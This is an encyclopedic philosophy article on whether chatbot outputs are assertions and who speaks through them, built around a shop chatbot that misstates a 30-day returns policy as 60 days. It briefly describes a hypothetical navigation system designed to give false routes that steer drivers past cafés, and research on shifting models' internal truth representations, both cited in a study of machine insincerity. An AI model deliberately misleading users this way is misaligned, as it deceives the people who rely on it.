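# Proxy-speaker and quasi-assertion accounts of machine utterances

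## What assertion is and why machine outputs raise the question of who speaks

In the philosophy of language, proxy-speaker and quasi-assertion accounts are two families of answers to the question of who, if anyone, has made a statement when a machine produces a sentence that reads like a statement of fact. On a proxy-speaker account, a person or company speaks through the machine, while on a quasi-assertion account, the machine itself does something that resembles making a statement and falls under similar rules. Philosophers were already discussing imaginary talking machines in the early 1970s. The question has since become practical, because companies now use chatbots to answer their customers.

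Suppose a shop sells headphones and runs a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can return an opened pair, and the reply on her screen reads, "Yes, you can return opened headphones within 60 days." The shop's written policy allows 30. Nobody at the shop wrote the reply or read it before she did, and the company that built the underlying model knows nothing about these headphones. On day 45 she takes them to the counter, and the shop refuses a refund. "But you told me 60 days," she says to the shop assistant, who had not told her that. It is hard to say whom her "you" refers to.

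"Output" is a neutral word for what appeared on her screen. It means text or speech that a machine produces, whether or not anybody says anything by it. The dispute is about what else the output is.

### Content, force and meaning

Speech acts are things people do by saying something, such as asking, promising, warning and giving orders. Assertion is the speech act of putting a proposition forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts it with other speech acts using three sentences. "There is beer in the fridge" would normally serve to assert something, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" to ask, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" to give an order. The three have much the same content, beer's being in the fridge, but they differ in force, which makes an utterance one speech act and not another.

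A sentence's grammar does not reliably show whether the speaker is asserting it. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. Donald Davidson added that no special sign could guarantee that a sentence is being asserted, since actors and people joking would use the sign too. So the plain, unhedged wording of the 60-day sentence does not show that anybody asserted it.

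Another distinction is between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. The standard example comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, and *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013) retells it in a discussion of machines that generate language. A referee writes a letter of recommendation that mentions only the student's regular attendance and grammatical English. The referee means that the student is unsuited to the position but never writes this, and the reader works it out by asking why anyone would send a letter that says so little.

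Some philosophers doubt that the chatbot's sentence has even the first kind of meaning, because they think meaningful language needs someone who intends to communicate. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can have its ordinary English meaning, and be true, without any mental states in the chatbot. They leave aside whether the chatbot means anything by it. One of their reasons is that people who complain about chatbots already assume that the text is meaningful. Nobody could accuse a chatbot of inventing a quotation, for example, without first reading the output as a claim about what some author wrote. The same seems true of the headphones case, where the customer has a grievance only because the sentence means that she had 60 days, and it is false. But a sentence in a grammar exercise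 can also be meaningful and false without anyone having asserted it, so the question of force is still open.

### What a speaker needs in order to assert

The Stanford entry sorts theories of assertion into four groups, each with several members. The debate about machines has mostly concerned a smaller set of ideas: that a speaker must have certain intentions, be subject to a certain rule, or take on a commitment.

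The appeal to intentions goes back to Grice (1957), who wanted in *Meaning* to separate telling someone a thing from merely letting them find out. He imagined showing Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. Mr. X would learn the same thing if someone had left the photograph in the room by accident. But he would draw a conclusion from a drawing of the scene only if he took the person who drew it to be informing him and not just doodling. Grice concluded that to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce a belief in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. The Stanford entry turns this into a definition of assertion, on which the speaker intends the hearer to believe that p, to recognise this intention, and to believe that p partly because of it.

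That requires a speaker to have intentions about another mind's beliefs and about that mind's grasp of those intentions. This may be too demanding even for people, since someone who is stonewalling keeps asserting something with no hope of convincing anyone. The requirement is not met in the headphones case, because nobody at the shop intended the customer to believe in a 60-day limit, and the owner would have wanted to prevent it. Grice noticed that devices do not fit his account easily. He observed that a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by that particular change. He still thought that the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions. That is easy to accept for a traffic light, because people chose the signal in advance and wanted it to convey exactly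 that message, but no one chose the figure "60" in the headphones case.

In *Knowing and asserting*, Timothy Williamson instead looked for rules that make assertion what it is, much as rules define a game. His proposal, now called the knowledge norm, is that one must assert p only if one knows p. Any rule of this form is a norm of assertion, and rival theorists replace knowledge with truth, belief or justified belief. Part of Williamson's evidence is that it sounds odd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining". To assert this properly, a speaker would have to know both halves. But if the speaker knows the second half, it is true, so the speaker does not know the first. The knowledge norm also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair response to a plain statement. Critics answer that a norm of justified belief explains these facts as well.

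On this kind of theory, an utterance is an assertion because it is subject to the rule, so a speaker who breaks the rule has still asserted. Williamson, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to give it. The 60-day sentence could therefore be an assertion even though it is false. If someone asserted it, that person broke the rule, since nobody can know what is false. But it is an assertion only if there was a speaker bound by the rule, and theorists disagree about what being bound requires. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) lists understanding the norm and intentionally committing oneself to it among the candidate requirements. If a speaker needs either of these in full, the rule-based theory has mental requirements that it had seemed to avoid.

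The idea of commitment comes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who compared asserting to signing a contract. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, argues that commitment covers two liabilities that philosophers have tended to conflate. The first is accountability, which means that others may blame the speaker if the claim turns out false. The second is what he calls discursive responsibility, a duty to defend the claim against fair challenges or else take it back. He tests for this duty with an example. If I say "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" and you ask whether it is true, I can answer that I don't know. If I say flatly that Luca kissed Mara, that answer is no longer acceptable. Marsili adds that asserting requires taking on the commitment by explicitly presenting the proposition as true, because a speaker can become committed in other ways.

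This account seems easier for machines to satisfy, since it requires social standing where Grice required intentions. It still involves some psychology, because William Alston, on whom Marsili draws, requires the speaker to take on the liability knowingly. In the headphones example, the customer can type "Is that true?" and the chatbot will either defend the 60-day claim or apologise and correct it. Williams and Bayne count this ability to defend, explain and retract among the reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. But only the shop can give the refund. Among people, the person who answers the challenge is usually also the one who makes good the mistake. Here the chatbot does the first and the shop does the second, and a good part of the dispute between proxy-speaker and quasi-assertion accounts is about which of these two parts of commitment matters more.

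### Bernard Williams's articulate machine

Half a century before such chatbots existed, the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, imagined a machine that made statements. He was writing about belief, and had identified five features of it. Beliefs aim at truth. Their simplest expression is an assertion. A person can assert something without believing it, or believe it without asserting it. Beliefs can rest on evidence. They help to explain what people do.

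The machine has, more or less, the first, second and fourth of these. It prints messages that express propositions, and Williams remarks that it doesn't need a speech synthesiser. It distinguishes the propositions it puts forward as true from those it uses only as hypotheses in an argument. Its sensors gather information about its surroundings, and some of its internal states arise from others by a process at least something like inference.

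The machine cannot be insincere, because nothing in its design would let it print one thing while believing another in order to mislead. Its internal state leads directly to the print-out, and if the wrong sentence comes out, something has broken. Williams thought this gap serious enough to call the machine's states "B-states" rather than beliefs. He also put its "assertions" in "heavy scare-quotes", because in his view the concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

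Williams nonetheless accepted that the machine knows things, such as when the aircraft leaves. When people ask who knows something, they are mostly looking for a reliable source of information, and a machine can be one. This complicates any quick use of Williamson's rule, because a machine could know that p, in Williams's sense, and print p without asserting it. Perhaps the customer was treating the chatbot as she would a departures board, although chatbots, unlike departures boards, use conversational phrases such as "happy to help".

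Williams's argument concerns machines whose design leaves no room for deceit, so it leaves open whether other machines could believe or assert. Nickel questions how far real machines share that design. Suppose that a coffee chain pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its cafés. The system gives false directions because it was designed to, and Nickel calls this a kind of insincerity in the machine's speech. It is at least as natural to call the engineers and the coffee chain the liars, in which case the example supports the idea that somebody speaks through the navigation system. More recent evidence concerns the direct route from a machine's internal state to its output. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside language models that track whether a statement is true. By shifting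 those patterns, they could make the models treat false statements as true. Such an internal state could in principle differ from the output, which would supply one ingredient of insincerity but not the decision to mislead.

### How a chatbot's reply comes about

At least three parties helped produce the 60-day sentence. The developer is the company that trains the model on a vast quantity of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting how a text continues. The developer then fine-tunes the model by having people rate sample replies and training it further to make the sorts of reply they prefer more likely. The deployer, here the shop, offers the model to others in a product. It writes standing instructions ("You are a friendly assistant; help customers with orders and returns") and may attach documents such as the returns policy. The user, here the customer, types a prompt. The model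 takes the instructions, documents and prompt as one long text and computes a probability for every word or fragment that might come next. The software draws one, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If the 30-day policy is among the attached documents, it makes "30" more probable, but it does not rule out "60", a figure that may have been common in the returns policies of other shops. Nobody could have listed the possible replies beforehand, because even ten plausible continuations at each of fifty steps would allow 10<sup>50</sup> replies to a single prompt, and the shop does not know what its customers will type. The developer may never see the shop's instructions.

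Older machines raised no such difficulty. A station loudspeaker that plays "Please mind the gap" repeats words that somebody chose. Nickel points out that the maker of a thermometer knows what it will display at any given temperature without looking at it. He contrasts this with Google Maps, which can almost instantly produce driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had ever considered. The engineers of a route planner still know that it will produce routes, whereas a general-purpose chatbot on a shop's website can produce a sentence on almost any subject, including a concession that the shop never made.

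A shop owner who puts a chatbot on the returns page expects it to produce sentences about returns, and a careful owner expects some of them to be wrong. But nobody foresaw this particular sentence, with this number in it. How much that matters depends on whether speaking through something requires foreseeing the particular words or only their general kind.

Nickel, writing about simpler systems, allowed that a machine could be the source of a sentence's content while its force came from the designer, the deployer or nobody. He proposed that a person or company can speak through the machine, so that the shop told the customer 60 days much as it might have done through a new and badly briefed sales assistant. Defenders of quasi-assertion hold that the machine itself performed an act close to assertion, subject to a norm modelled on assertion's. Fictionalists treat the conversation as make-believe,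 in which the customer plays along with a character and only the character tells her anything. Williams and Bayne think that the chatbot nearly asserts, in the way that a toddler who answers "zoo!" to a question about her day has some of what assertion takes but not yet all of it. Others hold that the customer read a false sentence about headphones that nobody asserted.

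## Speaking through other people: spokespersons, ghostwriters and groups

Nickel's comparison between the chatbot and a badly briefed sales assistant helps only if a shop can speak through its assistants. It surely can, since a company has no other way to tell anyone anything, but how this works is less clear. A proxy is someone whose words count, in the right conditions, as the speech act of another person or group, called the principal. Philosophers developed their theories of proxies with lawyers, press officers and estate agents in mind, and those who think people speak through machines have borrowed from these theories.

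### How a spokesperson's words come to count as someone else's

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones during the election campaign. Obama answered through his spokesman Kevin Lewis, who issued a prepared statement that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. A reporter wrote that Obama had asserted this through his spokesperson. In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig tries to explain how that can be true when Lewis made the statement.

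His explanation starts from chess. The rules say how a rook moves, but not which objects are rooks, so two players have to settle on the same objects, which could even be bottle tops. Being a rook is a status function, a term Ludwig takes from John Searle for a function that something can perform in dealings between people only because those people collectively accept that it has that function. A $20 bill also has a status function, but a gun does not, because it fires regardless of what anyone accepts. Collective acceptance need not involve an explicit agreement. It is enough that people who intend to do something together treat the same things as filling the same roles.

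Some status functions belong to people, who perform them by acting on purpose. Ludwig calls these status roles, and his examples include judges, senators and spokespersons. Someone in a status role can often give a status to other things, as a notary does by stamping an agreement. A spokesperson does this with her utterances. The principal first authorizes her to speak for him. The audience must understand the general practice of using spokespersons and know that she has this role. When she then speaks in the role, her utterance commits the principal as if he had asserted it himself, which the same sentence from a passer-by would not do. It has this effect because the people involved accept the arrangement.

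Ludwig thinks that neither the principal nor the spokesperson asserts anything in the ordinary sense. The principal may be asleep or even dead when the spokesperson speaks. He contributes by setting up the arrangement, much as a general has a part in what the army does. The spokesperson is not speaking in her own voice. Ludwig mentions a spokesman who denied, on Richard Nixon's behalf, that a certain decision had ever come before Nixon. If Nixon knew this to be false, then Nixon was the liar, whatever the spokesman privately thought. But the spokesman also performed a speech act of his own, which Ludwig calls asserting on behalf of another. Its point is to represent the principal as representing something to be so. The spokesman performs it sincerely if he believes he is saying what the principal wants him to say.

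This makes a proxy different from a tape recording. On a recording of Obama, "I" would refer to Obama, but if Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", listeners would have taken "I" to mean Lewis. A human proxy uses words with a meaning he intends, in his own context.

Groups complicate this because a chess club can speak only through people, whereas Obama could have made the denial himself. Ludwig doubts that the club is an agent over and above its members. When its spokesperson announces something, he thinks, the members commit themselves to treating it as settled in their planning. In his example, a club will meet at the library if the location is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate. A different third of the members votes no on each question, so each passes by two to one, and the club announces that the library meets all its conditions. No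 member believes this, but Ludwig still counts the announcement as sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. So the fact that nobody at the headphones shop believed in a 60-day limit does not by itself show that the shop never announced one. But the club's members had voted on every part of their announcement, whereas nobody at the shop had decided anything about 60 days.

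### Authority over a subject

Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, distinguishes two ways in which groups assert. Tourists stranded on a desert island might work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. This is coordinated group assertion. It happens if and only if the members coordinate their individual acts in such a way that every one of them does "reasonably intend to convey that p together in virtue of these acts". Far more often, a group asserts through someone with the authority to speak for it, which Lackey calls authority-based group assertion. A group G asserts that p in this way if and only if p belongs to some domain d, and a spokesperson S meets these conditions:

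- (i) S "reasonably intends to convey the information that p" by means of the "communicable content" of one or more acts of communication;
- (ii) S "has the authority to convey the information in d";
- (iii) S "acts in this way in virtue of S's authority as a representative of G".

Whether a spokesperson's statement counts as the group's assertion depends largely on whether its subject falls within her domain of authority. In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outsider as its spokesperson and tells her that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, someone asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has ever heard of, and she replies that it does not. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has asserted this, because the spokesperson had authority over the safety of smoking and the question fell within it.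 If she had announced that the company's favourite film was *Citizen Kane*, she would have been speaking only for herself. Condition (iii) deals with a different case, in which a spokesman on holiday admits to his wife that the company ignored good evidence. The subject is within his authority, but he is talking to her as a husband.

Ludwig would probably accept the verdict about disease X for a narrower reason. He allows reporters to attribute a claim to the principal if it is reasonably close to the official message or follows straightforwardly from it, and "smoking does not cause disease X" follows from "smoking is safe". A 60-day limit does not follow from a 30-day policy. But Ludwig adds that a group can authorize its spokesperson to make policy as well as report it, and she can then commit the group to things it never intended. An assistant with the power to offer generous terms could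 therefore bind the shop to 60 days. The case is harder if the assistant only has the power to explain the existing terms.

Lackey also goes further than Ludwig in saying that spokespersons assert nothing at all. She imagines the chair of a university department telling the administration about hiring plans. The chair can do her job properly without believing or knowing what she says, since her job is to say what best reflects the department's view. Lackey concludes that any norm of assertion, such as Williamson's knowledge norm, applies to the department. This is a good argument that the chair isn't asserting in her own name, but a weaker one against Ludwig's idea that she performs some other speech act, because Lackey has just described a norm for that act.

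The disease X case is awkward for a Gricean, because the company had no intention about disease X for anyone to recognise. Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, uses cases like this to argue that someone is the speaker behind a speech act because they bear certain responsibilities for it, not because they have the communicative intention. Her example is a negotiator whom a group, such as a union, has empowered to accept or reject offers. The union does not know in advance what she will say and may hear about it only later, yet when she accepts an offer, the union has accepted. One could reply that the union had intended all along to accept if the other side met its demands. Paterson answers that the negotiator wants the other side to recognise an acceptance, whereas the union's intention was only a plan about when to accept. Having such a plan is also different from carrying it out, since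 someone who intends to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast may see the forecast and still leave the umbrella at home.

On Paterson's view, a shop could be the speaker of a sentence that nobody at the shop intended. But she does not say that a speech act can occur without any communicative intention. In her example, the negotiator has the intention, even though the union is the speaker.

Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, would drop the division into two kinds and treat authority as the distinguishing feature of all group assertion. One objection to the division is that it fails to exclude groups that are themselves proxies for an individual. For example, a minister's press office is a group that speaks through representatives, but its statements may be the minister's rather than its own.

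### Writing for someone and speaking for someone

In his essay *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the utterance, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual conversation, one person usually has all three roles. A ghostwriter is only the author. A spokesperson is only the animator when she reads out a prepared statement, and both animator and author when she answers questions in her own words, but she is not the principal in either case.

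Ghostwriters and spokespersons also differ in when their words create a commitment. A ghostwritten sentence commits nobody until the client adopts it, whereas a spokesperson's sentence can commit her principal as soon as she utters it, even if the principal has not heard it first.

Suppose a speechwriter drafts a speech for a mayor and types "4,000 new homes" where the plan says 400. The mayor has no time to check the draft and reads it aloud to an audience. She is animator and principal, and she has told the audience 4,000, because she adopted the speech by delivering it. Suppose instead that she falls ill and her staff post the speech on her website under her name. She has not written, spoken or even seen the sentence. If she has told anyone 4,000, it is because she authorized her staff to publish speeches for her, which makes this a case of speaking through a proxy. On Ludwig's account,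 she could fairly say that she meant to announce a housing plan but not that number. He also thinks that if she learns what the website says and leaves it there, people may be entitled to treat her silence as endorsement. Adopting a proxy's words afterwards, or ratifying them, makes her answerable for the number from then on, but it does not mean that she intended it all along.

Press officers who improvise raise the same problem. Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department under Obama, once explained on television how better job opportunities could help to defeat the Islamic State. "I think there's a few stages here," she began, and then said that the US was currently trying to remove the group's leaders and fighters from the battlefield. Ludwig thinks it fair to report that the administration asserted that it had a plan in several stages, but silly to report that it asserted that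 Harf thought there were several stages. He attributes the general content to the principal and the details to the spokesperson. Ludwig (2017) makes a parallel point about actions in *Proxy Agency*. If I give someone a power of attorney over my investments, I buy whatever shares she picks, but I do not intentionally buy those shares in particular.

The line between the levels is vague, and principals can benefit from that. When Trump's spokeswoman Sarah Huckabee Sanders was asked whether he disbelieved Obama's denial, she said that she herself was "just not buying that" and that she could not speak for the president on the point. Ludwig reads this as a way to invite viewers to take her view as the administration's while leaving the administration free to deny it.

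Lackey distinguishes between two kinds of spokesperson who exceed their brief, the rogue and the bad. Suppose that two spokespersons for Philip Morris both say, at the same press conference, that smoking causes emphysema. One is a whistleblower who wants to expose the company, and the other wasn't listening at board meetings. According to Lackey, the whistleblower has gone rogue and speaks only for herself, so the company can disown her statement. The inattentive spokesperson was doing her job, though badly, so Philip Morris has made the assertion. The company can retract it but cannot truthfully deny having made it. Lackey compares the rogue's statement to words spoken under hypnosis, and the bad spokesperson's to words spoken while drunk, which the speaker has to take back afterwards.

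Ludwig seems to disagree about the inattentive spokesperson. He says a principal can legitimately disavow a statement that clearly goes against what the spokesperson was supposed to convey, and he makes no exception for honest mistakes. One of his examples is Sean Spicer, Trump's press secretary, who said in 2017 that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons. Nobody took the administration to be committed to that. How Lackey should treat the case is less obvious, since Spicer was comparing Hitler with Bashar al-Assad, and he presumably had authority to speak about Syria.

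A new sales assistant might misremember the 30-day limit her manager told her about and tell the headphones customer 60 days. On Lackey's account, the shop has told the customer 60 days and must now retract that, whereas on Ludwig's it can deny having said so. Lackey's answer seems better from the customer's point of view, since the customer can tell that the assistant is there to answer questions about returns but cannot know what the manager told her. Ludwig's fits how people treat a press secretary's gaffes, perhaps because the audience can often see that something has gone wrong. A chatbot's false answer about returns is more like the assistant's slip than a whistleblower's defiance, so Lackey and Ludwig's disagreement about careless proxies matters more for machines than their agreement about rogue ones.

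### Blame and compensation

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, asks who is responsible for the results of acting through a proxy, rather than whose statement it is. He treats acting through a proxy as one action made up of two events: the authorization, in which the principal transfers a limited power to act to the proxy, and the execution, in which the proxy uses that power. Principals can transfer only powers they have, so nobody can authorize an estate agent to sell a house that belongs to someone else.

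Both the proxy and the principal are to blame, because both intentionally took part. When an owner sells a defective house through an agent, both are at fault if they knew or should have known about the defect. Either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their own fault. Who must pay compensation, however, depends on whether the proxy kept within the power she was given. If she did, the principal is the author of the action and must pay for any damage. If she went beyond it, she is the author and must pay, though the principal may also be liable for having supervised her poorly.

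Garcia-Godinez counts negligence in following instructions as exceeding the proxy's power. If the sales assistant who misremembered the limit was the shop's proxy in the first place, she would therefore be the 60-day statement's author. Lackey reaches the opposite verdict. Garcia-Godinez's rule also disadvantages outsiders. In his example, a company forbids its spokesperson to discuss prices, but she doesn't learn of the change and reveals them. He thinks the company may be able to avoid liability because she acted outside her amended authority. Someone who relied on her words would have had even less chance than she did of knowing about the change.

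His contrast between proxies and things for which people are merely liable is more helpful for thinking about machines. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage it does, but the dog is not the owner's proxy, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything. So a duty to pay does not establish who acted. Even if the shop ought to refund the headphones, it might owe the money as a dog owner does, without having told the customer anything. The division of blame also assumes a proxy who can give reasons for what she did. Garcia-Godinez insists that proxies are autonomous agents, not instruments.

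### A checklist for proxies

These cases suggest five questions about anything that supposedly speaks for someone else. The philosophers disagree, at least in part, about four of them.

1. Did the principal appoint the proxy? Disputed. Garcia-Godinez requires an agreement between them. Lackey thinks that authority can also come from tradition, or from nobody objecting, as when one protester keeps talking to reporters until she has become the group's spokesperson. She also denies that the audience must accept the appointment. If a police chief appoints a woman as spokesperson and a sexist town refuses to listen to her, she still speaks for the police. Ludwig replies that the acceptance that matters is that of the much larger community that upholds the legal system.

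2. Did the proxy accept the role? Disputed. Garcia-Godinez says that nobody can impose such a role, and Ludwig contrasts it with that of a prisoner of war, which people have whether they accept it or not. But Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?* (2024), a programme with the philosopher Wendy Salkin, points out that some people simply get drafted into speaking for others. Lackey's conditions do not mention acceptance, although it is hard to see how anyone could act in virtue of her authority as a representative without some idea that she was one.

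3. Was the statement within the proxy's scope? Everybody accepts that there are limits. They disagree about whether a careless mistake on a permitted subject falls outside them.

4. Did the proxy understand what she was saying? This is the least disputed item where human beings are concerned, and the most troublesome for anyone who wants to extend the theory to machines. Ludwig's spokesperson has to mean something by her words, and Lackey's has to intend to convey information. Lackey considers a committee whose three members each enter a claim into an automated system, which combines them and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view before any member has seen it. She denies that this is strictly a group assertion, because nobody intends to convey the conclusion. Readers learn it from the system, she says, and not from the committee.

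5. Could the principal correct the statement, and what would the correction do? Disputed. Deborah Tollefsen, whose account Lackey criticises, holds that a group testifies through a spokesperson only if it does not object to what she says on its behalf. Lackey answers that an objection might come years later, and that Philip Morris could then escape responsibility by denying that it had ever testified to the safety of smoking. For her a correction withdraws an assertion that the company did make. Ludwig lets the principal disown the statement altogether, but only where the spokesperson went beyond her authority or filled in details that the principal had left open.

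## The view that people or companies speak through the machine

Nickel argues that a company can speak through software such as a route planner, even though the software never agreed to speak for the company and doesn't understand what a road is. He first works out how much the machine contributes to a message, and then asks who is responsible for the message.

### Content from the machine, force from somebody else

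Nickel coins the term "speech actant" for any original source of a linguistic message, human or not. A telephone or a printed book is only a medium, because it passes on messages that somebody has already composed. Something that produces meaningful messages is a speech actant if it satisfies five conditions, which it can do more or less fully:

1. The content and force of the message come from the entity itself, through its own processes of inference and language production.
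2. The entity delivers the message actively, or in other words utters it.
3. It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance good or bad in its context, such as relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to its own related states and to the truth.
5. The message could in principle be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the relevant norms of assertion.

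The last condition is weaker than Bernard Williams's requirement that a speaker be able to decide to mislead, because the departure can come from whoever designed the machine.

A thermometer fails the test because it draws no inferences and combines no information. A drive-through sign that shows each driver how many customers have come before fails too, even though it displays a new sentence for every car. Nickel also excludes software that translates or summarises, because it is meant to pass on what a source text already contains. By that standard, a chatbot that correctly restated the shop's 30-day policy might be a mere medium for the policy, while the chatbot that came up with 60 days is more plausibly the author of its sentence.

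Route planners do much better. The software takes a starting point, a destination and a digital map, computes a sequence of named points and distances, and turns the sequence into sentences. The crudest method puts street names into templates, which produces repetitive directions that people struggle to remember. Better systems therefore add landmarks, group the steps into parts and adjust for traffic or for how well the user knows the area. Nickel concludes that the content is original, relevant and sensitive to the truth. He adds that much of the intelligence in it is human, because people spent millennia laying out and naming the roads on the map and developed the vocabulary for giving directions along with them. The planner can thus produce sensible directions without general intelligence.

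Constructing a sentence is different from doing something with it, such as asserting or promising. Designers can easily make a machine's messages appear to have force, and even implied meaning. In Nickel's example, an automatic letter after a cancer test says "We are sorry to deliver bad news" and never mentions cancer. The patient still understands it, and she doesn't have to suppose that the computer has intentions, because she can ask what a human being would mean by those words in that situation. But this leaves open whose force it is. Nickel thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion. People can learn things from a machine, but it cannot vouch for its own reliability by taking responsibility for what it produced.

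His solution is that the machine supplies the content, while the force comes from the person or company that bears ultimate responsibility, if there is one. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the exact price or which brands the store has, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to be able to speak and to adapt a little to what she finds, but she doesn't need to be able to run her own life. If someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer.

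Nickel adds the proviso that Bart is responsible so long as Lisa did her job adequately. The headphones chatbot did not, so a closer parallel is his example of an airline whose automated system sells tickets at old prices because it has missed some recent increases. The airline might argue that the sales are not binding, since they did not reflect its intentions. Nickel regards this as a danger of proxy speech, because a company could use the machine to obscure its responsibility. But he doesn't say that the airline must be wrong. He thinks legal and institutional norms will partly settle when a computer speaks for someone, and for whom.

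On Nickel's account, the shop told the customer 60 days if law or custom makes it answerable for the chatbot's outputs. If neither does, perhaps nobody told her anything. This seems slightly backwards, since one would expect the shop to be answerable because it had spoken. Nickel could reply that human proxies work the same way, since on Ludwig's account a spokesperson's words commit her principal only because people accept the arrangement.

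### Objectives in place of intentions

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, complain that Nickel never makes clear whether machines perform speech acts. He counts them as speech actants "to a substantial degree", but nobody makes a promise to a degree. The complaint is a little unfair, because Nickel mainly applies the idea of degree to a machine's authorship of its content. Still, Green and Michel give a more definite answer. They hold that some possible machines could perform speech acts as proxies, under tightly limited conditions.

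Green and Michel begin with signals, which biologists understand as traits or behaviour whose function is to convey information. The bright skin of a poisonous tree frog signals that the frog is toxic, although the frog intends nothing by it. A signal can also be false, as when a harmless mutant is born with the same colours. If people design a system to convey the information that its sentences encode, it "verbally signals" the information in any indicative sentence it produces. The chatbot in the headphones case plausibly does this when it produces the 60-day sentence. Green and Michel accept that verbal signaling, like the frog's colouring, falls short of a speech act.

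An intention of the kind Grice described seems to be missing. Green and Michel borrow the philosopher David Armstrong's proposal to replace intentions with objectives. Someone can have an objective without much confidence of achieving it. Green and Michel see a further advantage in objectives, since some kinds of intention seem tied to consciousness, whereas something without consciousness could still have objectives.

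For Green and Michel, an objective is more than a goal. A heat-seeking missile has a goal, because it keeps adjusting its course until it hits something, but nobody needs to credit it with mental representations to explain this. An objective requires such representations. For example, a system believes that a marble is in a bowl if it represents the marble as being there and treats that representation as showing how things are. It must also be complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice, and able to infer that the marble is not in the cup. A system of similar complexity has an objective if it represents the marble as something to be put in the bowl.

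### Putting existing commitments into words

Grice's speaker also wants the audience to recognise what the speaker is trying to do, and this condition is hard for a machine to meet. Green and Michel use recorded and conditional speech acts to argue that a proxy doesn't need to meet it.

Recordings are the easy case, because someone who writes "Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania" makes the assertion herself, and the ink is only a lasting record of it. Through conditional speech acts, people can also acquire commitments to things they have never said. Suppose that in October 2020 a woman asserted that if Joe Biden won the presidential election, he would tackle the pandemic. She did not assert that he would tackle it, but once he won, she was committed to that claim, and she was mistaken if he then failed to tackle the pandemic.

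Governments acquire huge numbers of commitments. If a state taxes income at 6 per cent and someone earns $50,000, the state is committed to demanding $3,000, although it may not have asked for anything yet. A tax collector turns the commitment into an actual demand. In Green and Michel's example, a Missouri official writes to a taxpayer who has paid $1,234 when she owed $1,432, asks for the missing $198 and warns her about a surcharge. The official presumably has some objective in writing, but it need not be the more complicated one that Grice requires. Green and Michel think the letter still contains assertions, a request and a warning, because the official has the state's authority and stays within its commitments.

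They then replace the official with machines. Traffic I is an imaginary system in a German district, linked to roadside cameras. It sends a letter to a driver who did 100 km/h where the limit was 80, telling him to pay 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts this, because it has goals but no objectives. RobotCops are more sophisticated. They patrol the hard shoulder, measure speeds, follow the weather forecast and consult ten years of traffic statistics. When they stop a driver, they can ask about the circumstances and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that if beliefs and desires help to explain what a human police officer does, they can help to explain what a RobotCop does too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

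1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal falls within the principal's commitments.
2. When a machine does this, it performs a speech act by producing sentences with communicative objectives, even though it lacks the further objective of having the audience recognise them.
3. So some machines perform speech acts in this way.

Green and Michel use Traffic I to support the argument's first premise, but Traffic I is also a counterexample to the second, since it signals as a proxy, within the district's commitments, and has no objectives. The obvious fix is to restrict both premises to machines that have objectives, but the argument then depends entirely on RobotCops, which do not exist. Green and Michel accept that their conclusion is about machines that are technologically possible, not ones they knew had been built.

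Green and Michel consider the objection that this makes speaking too easy. Some speech acts depend so heavily on convention that the speaker's intentions hardly matter, and perhaps a principal could appoint nearly anything to perform those. They agree that a proxy needs no minimum of intelligence to be appointed. But they deny that assertions and warnings depend on that sort of convention, and a RobotCop can perform both.

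Another objection holds that machines cannot assert because only something that could lie can assert, lying is immoral, and nobody can morally assess a machine. Green and Michel reply that the moral rule against lying regulates assertion but is not part of what makes something an assertion. Just as there could be traffic without traffic laws, a community could make assertions under a non-moral rule against saying what one believes to be false. They add that even if every actual lie is immoral, this has no bearing on RobotCops, which are not actual. This last point does not extend to existing chatbots, such as those that already answer customers.

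The headphones case is difficult for Green and Michel. If the customer bought her headphones on 15 May, the 30-day policy commits the shop to taking them back until 14 June, and a chatbot that gave her this date would be doing what the Missouri official did. But the policy does not commit the shop to 60 days, so their argument, read strictly, does not show that the 60-day sentence was the shop's speech act. It doesn't rule this out either, because they offer only sufficient conditions.

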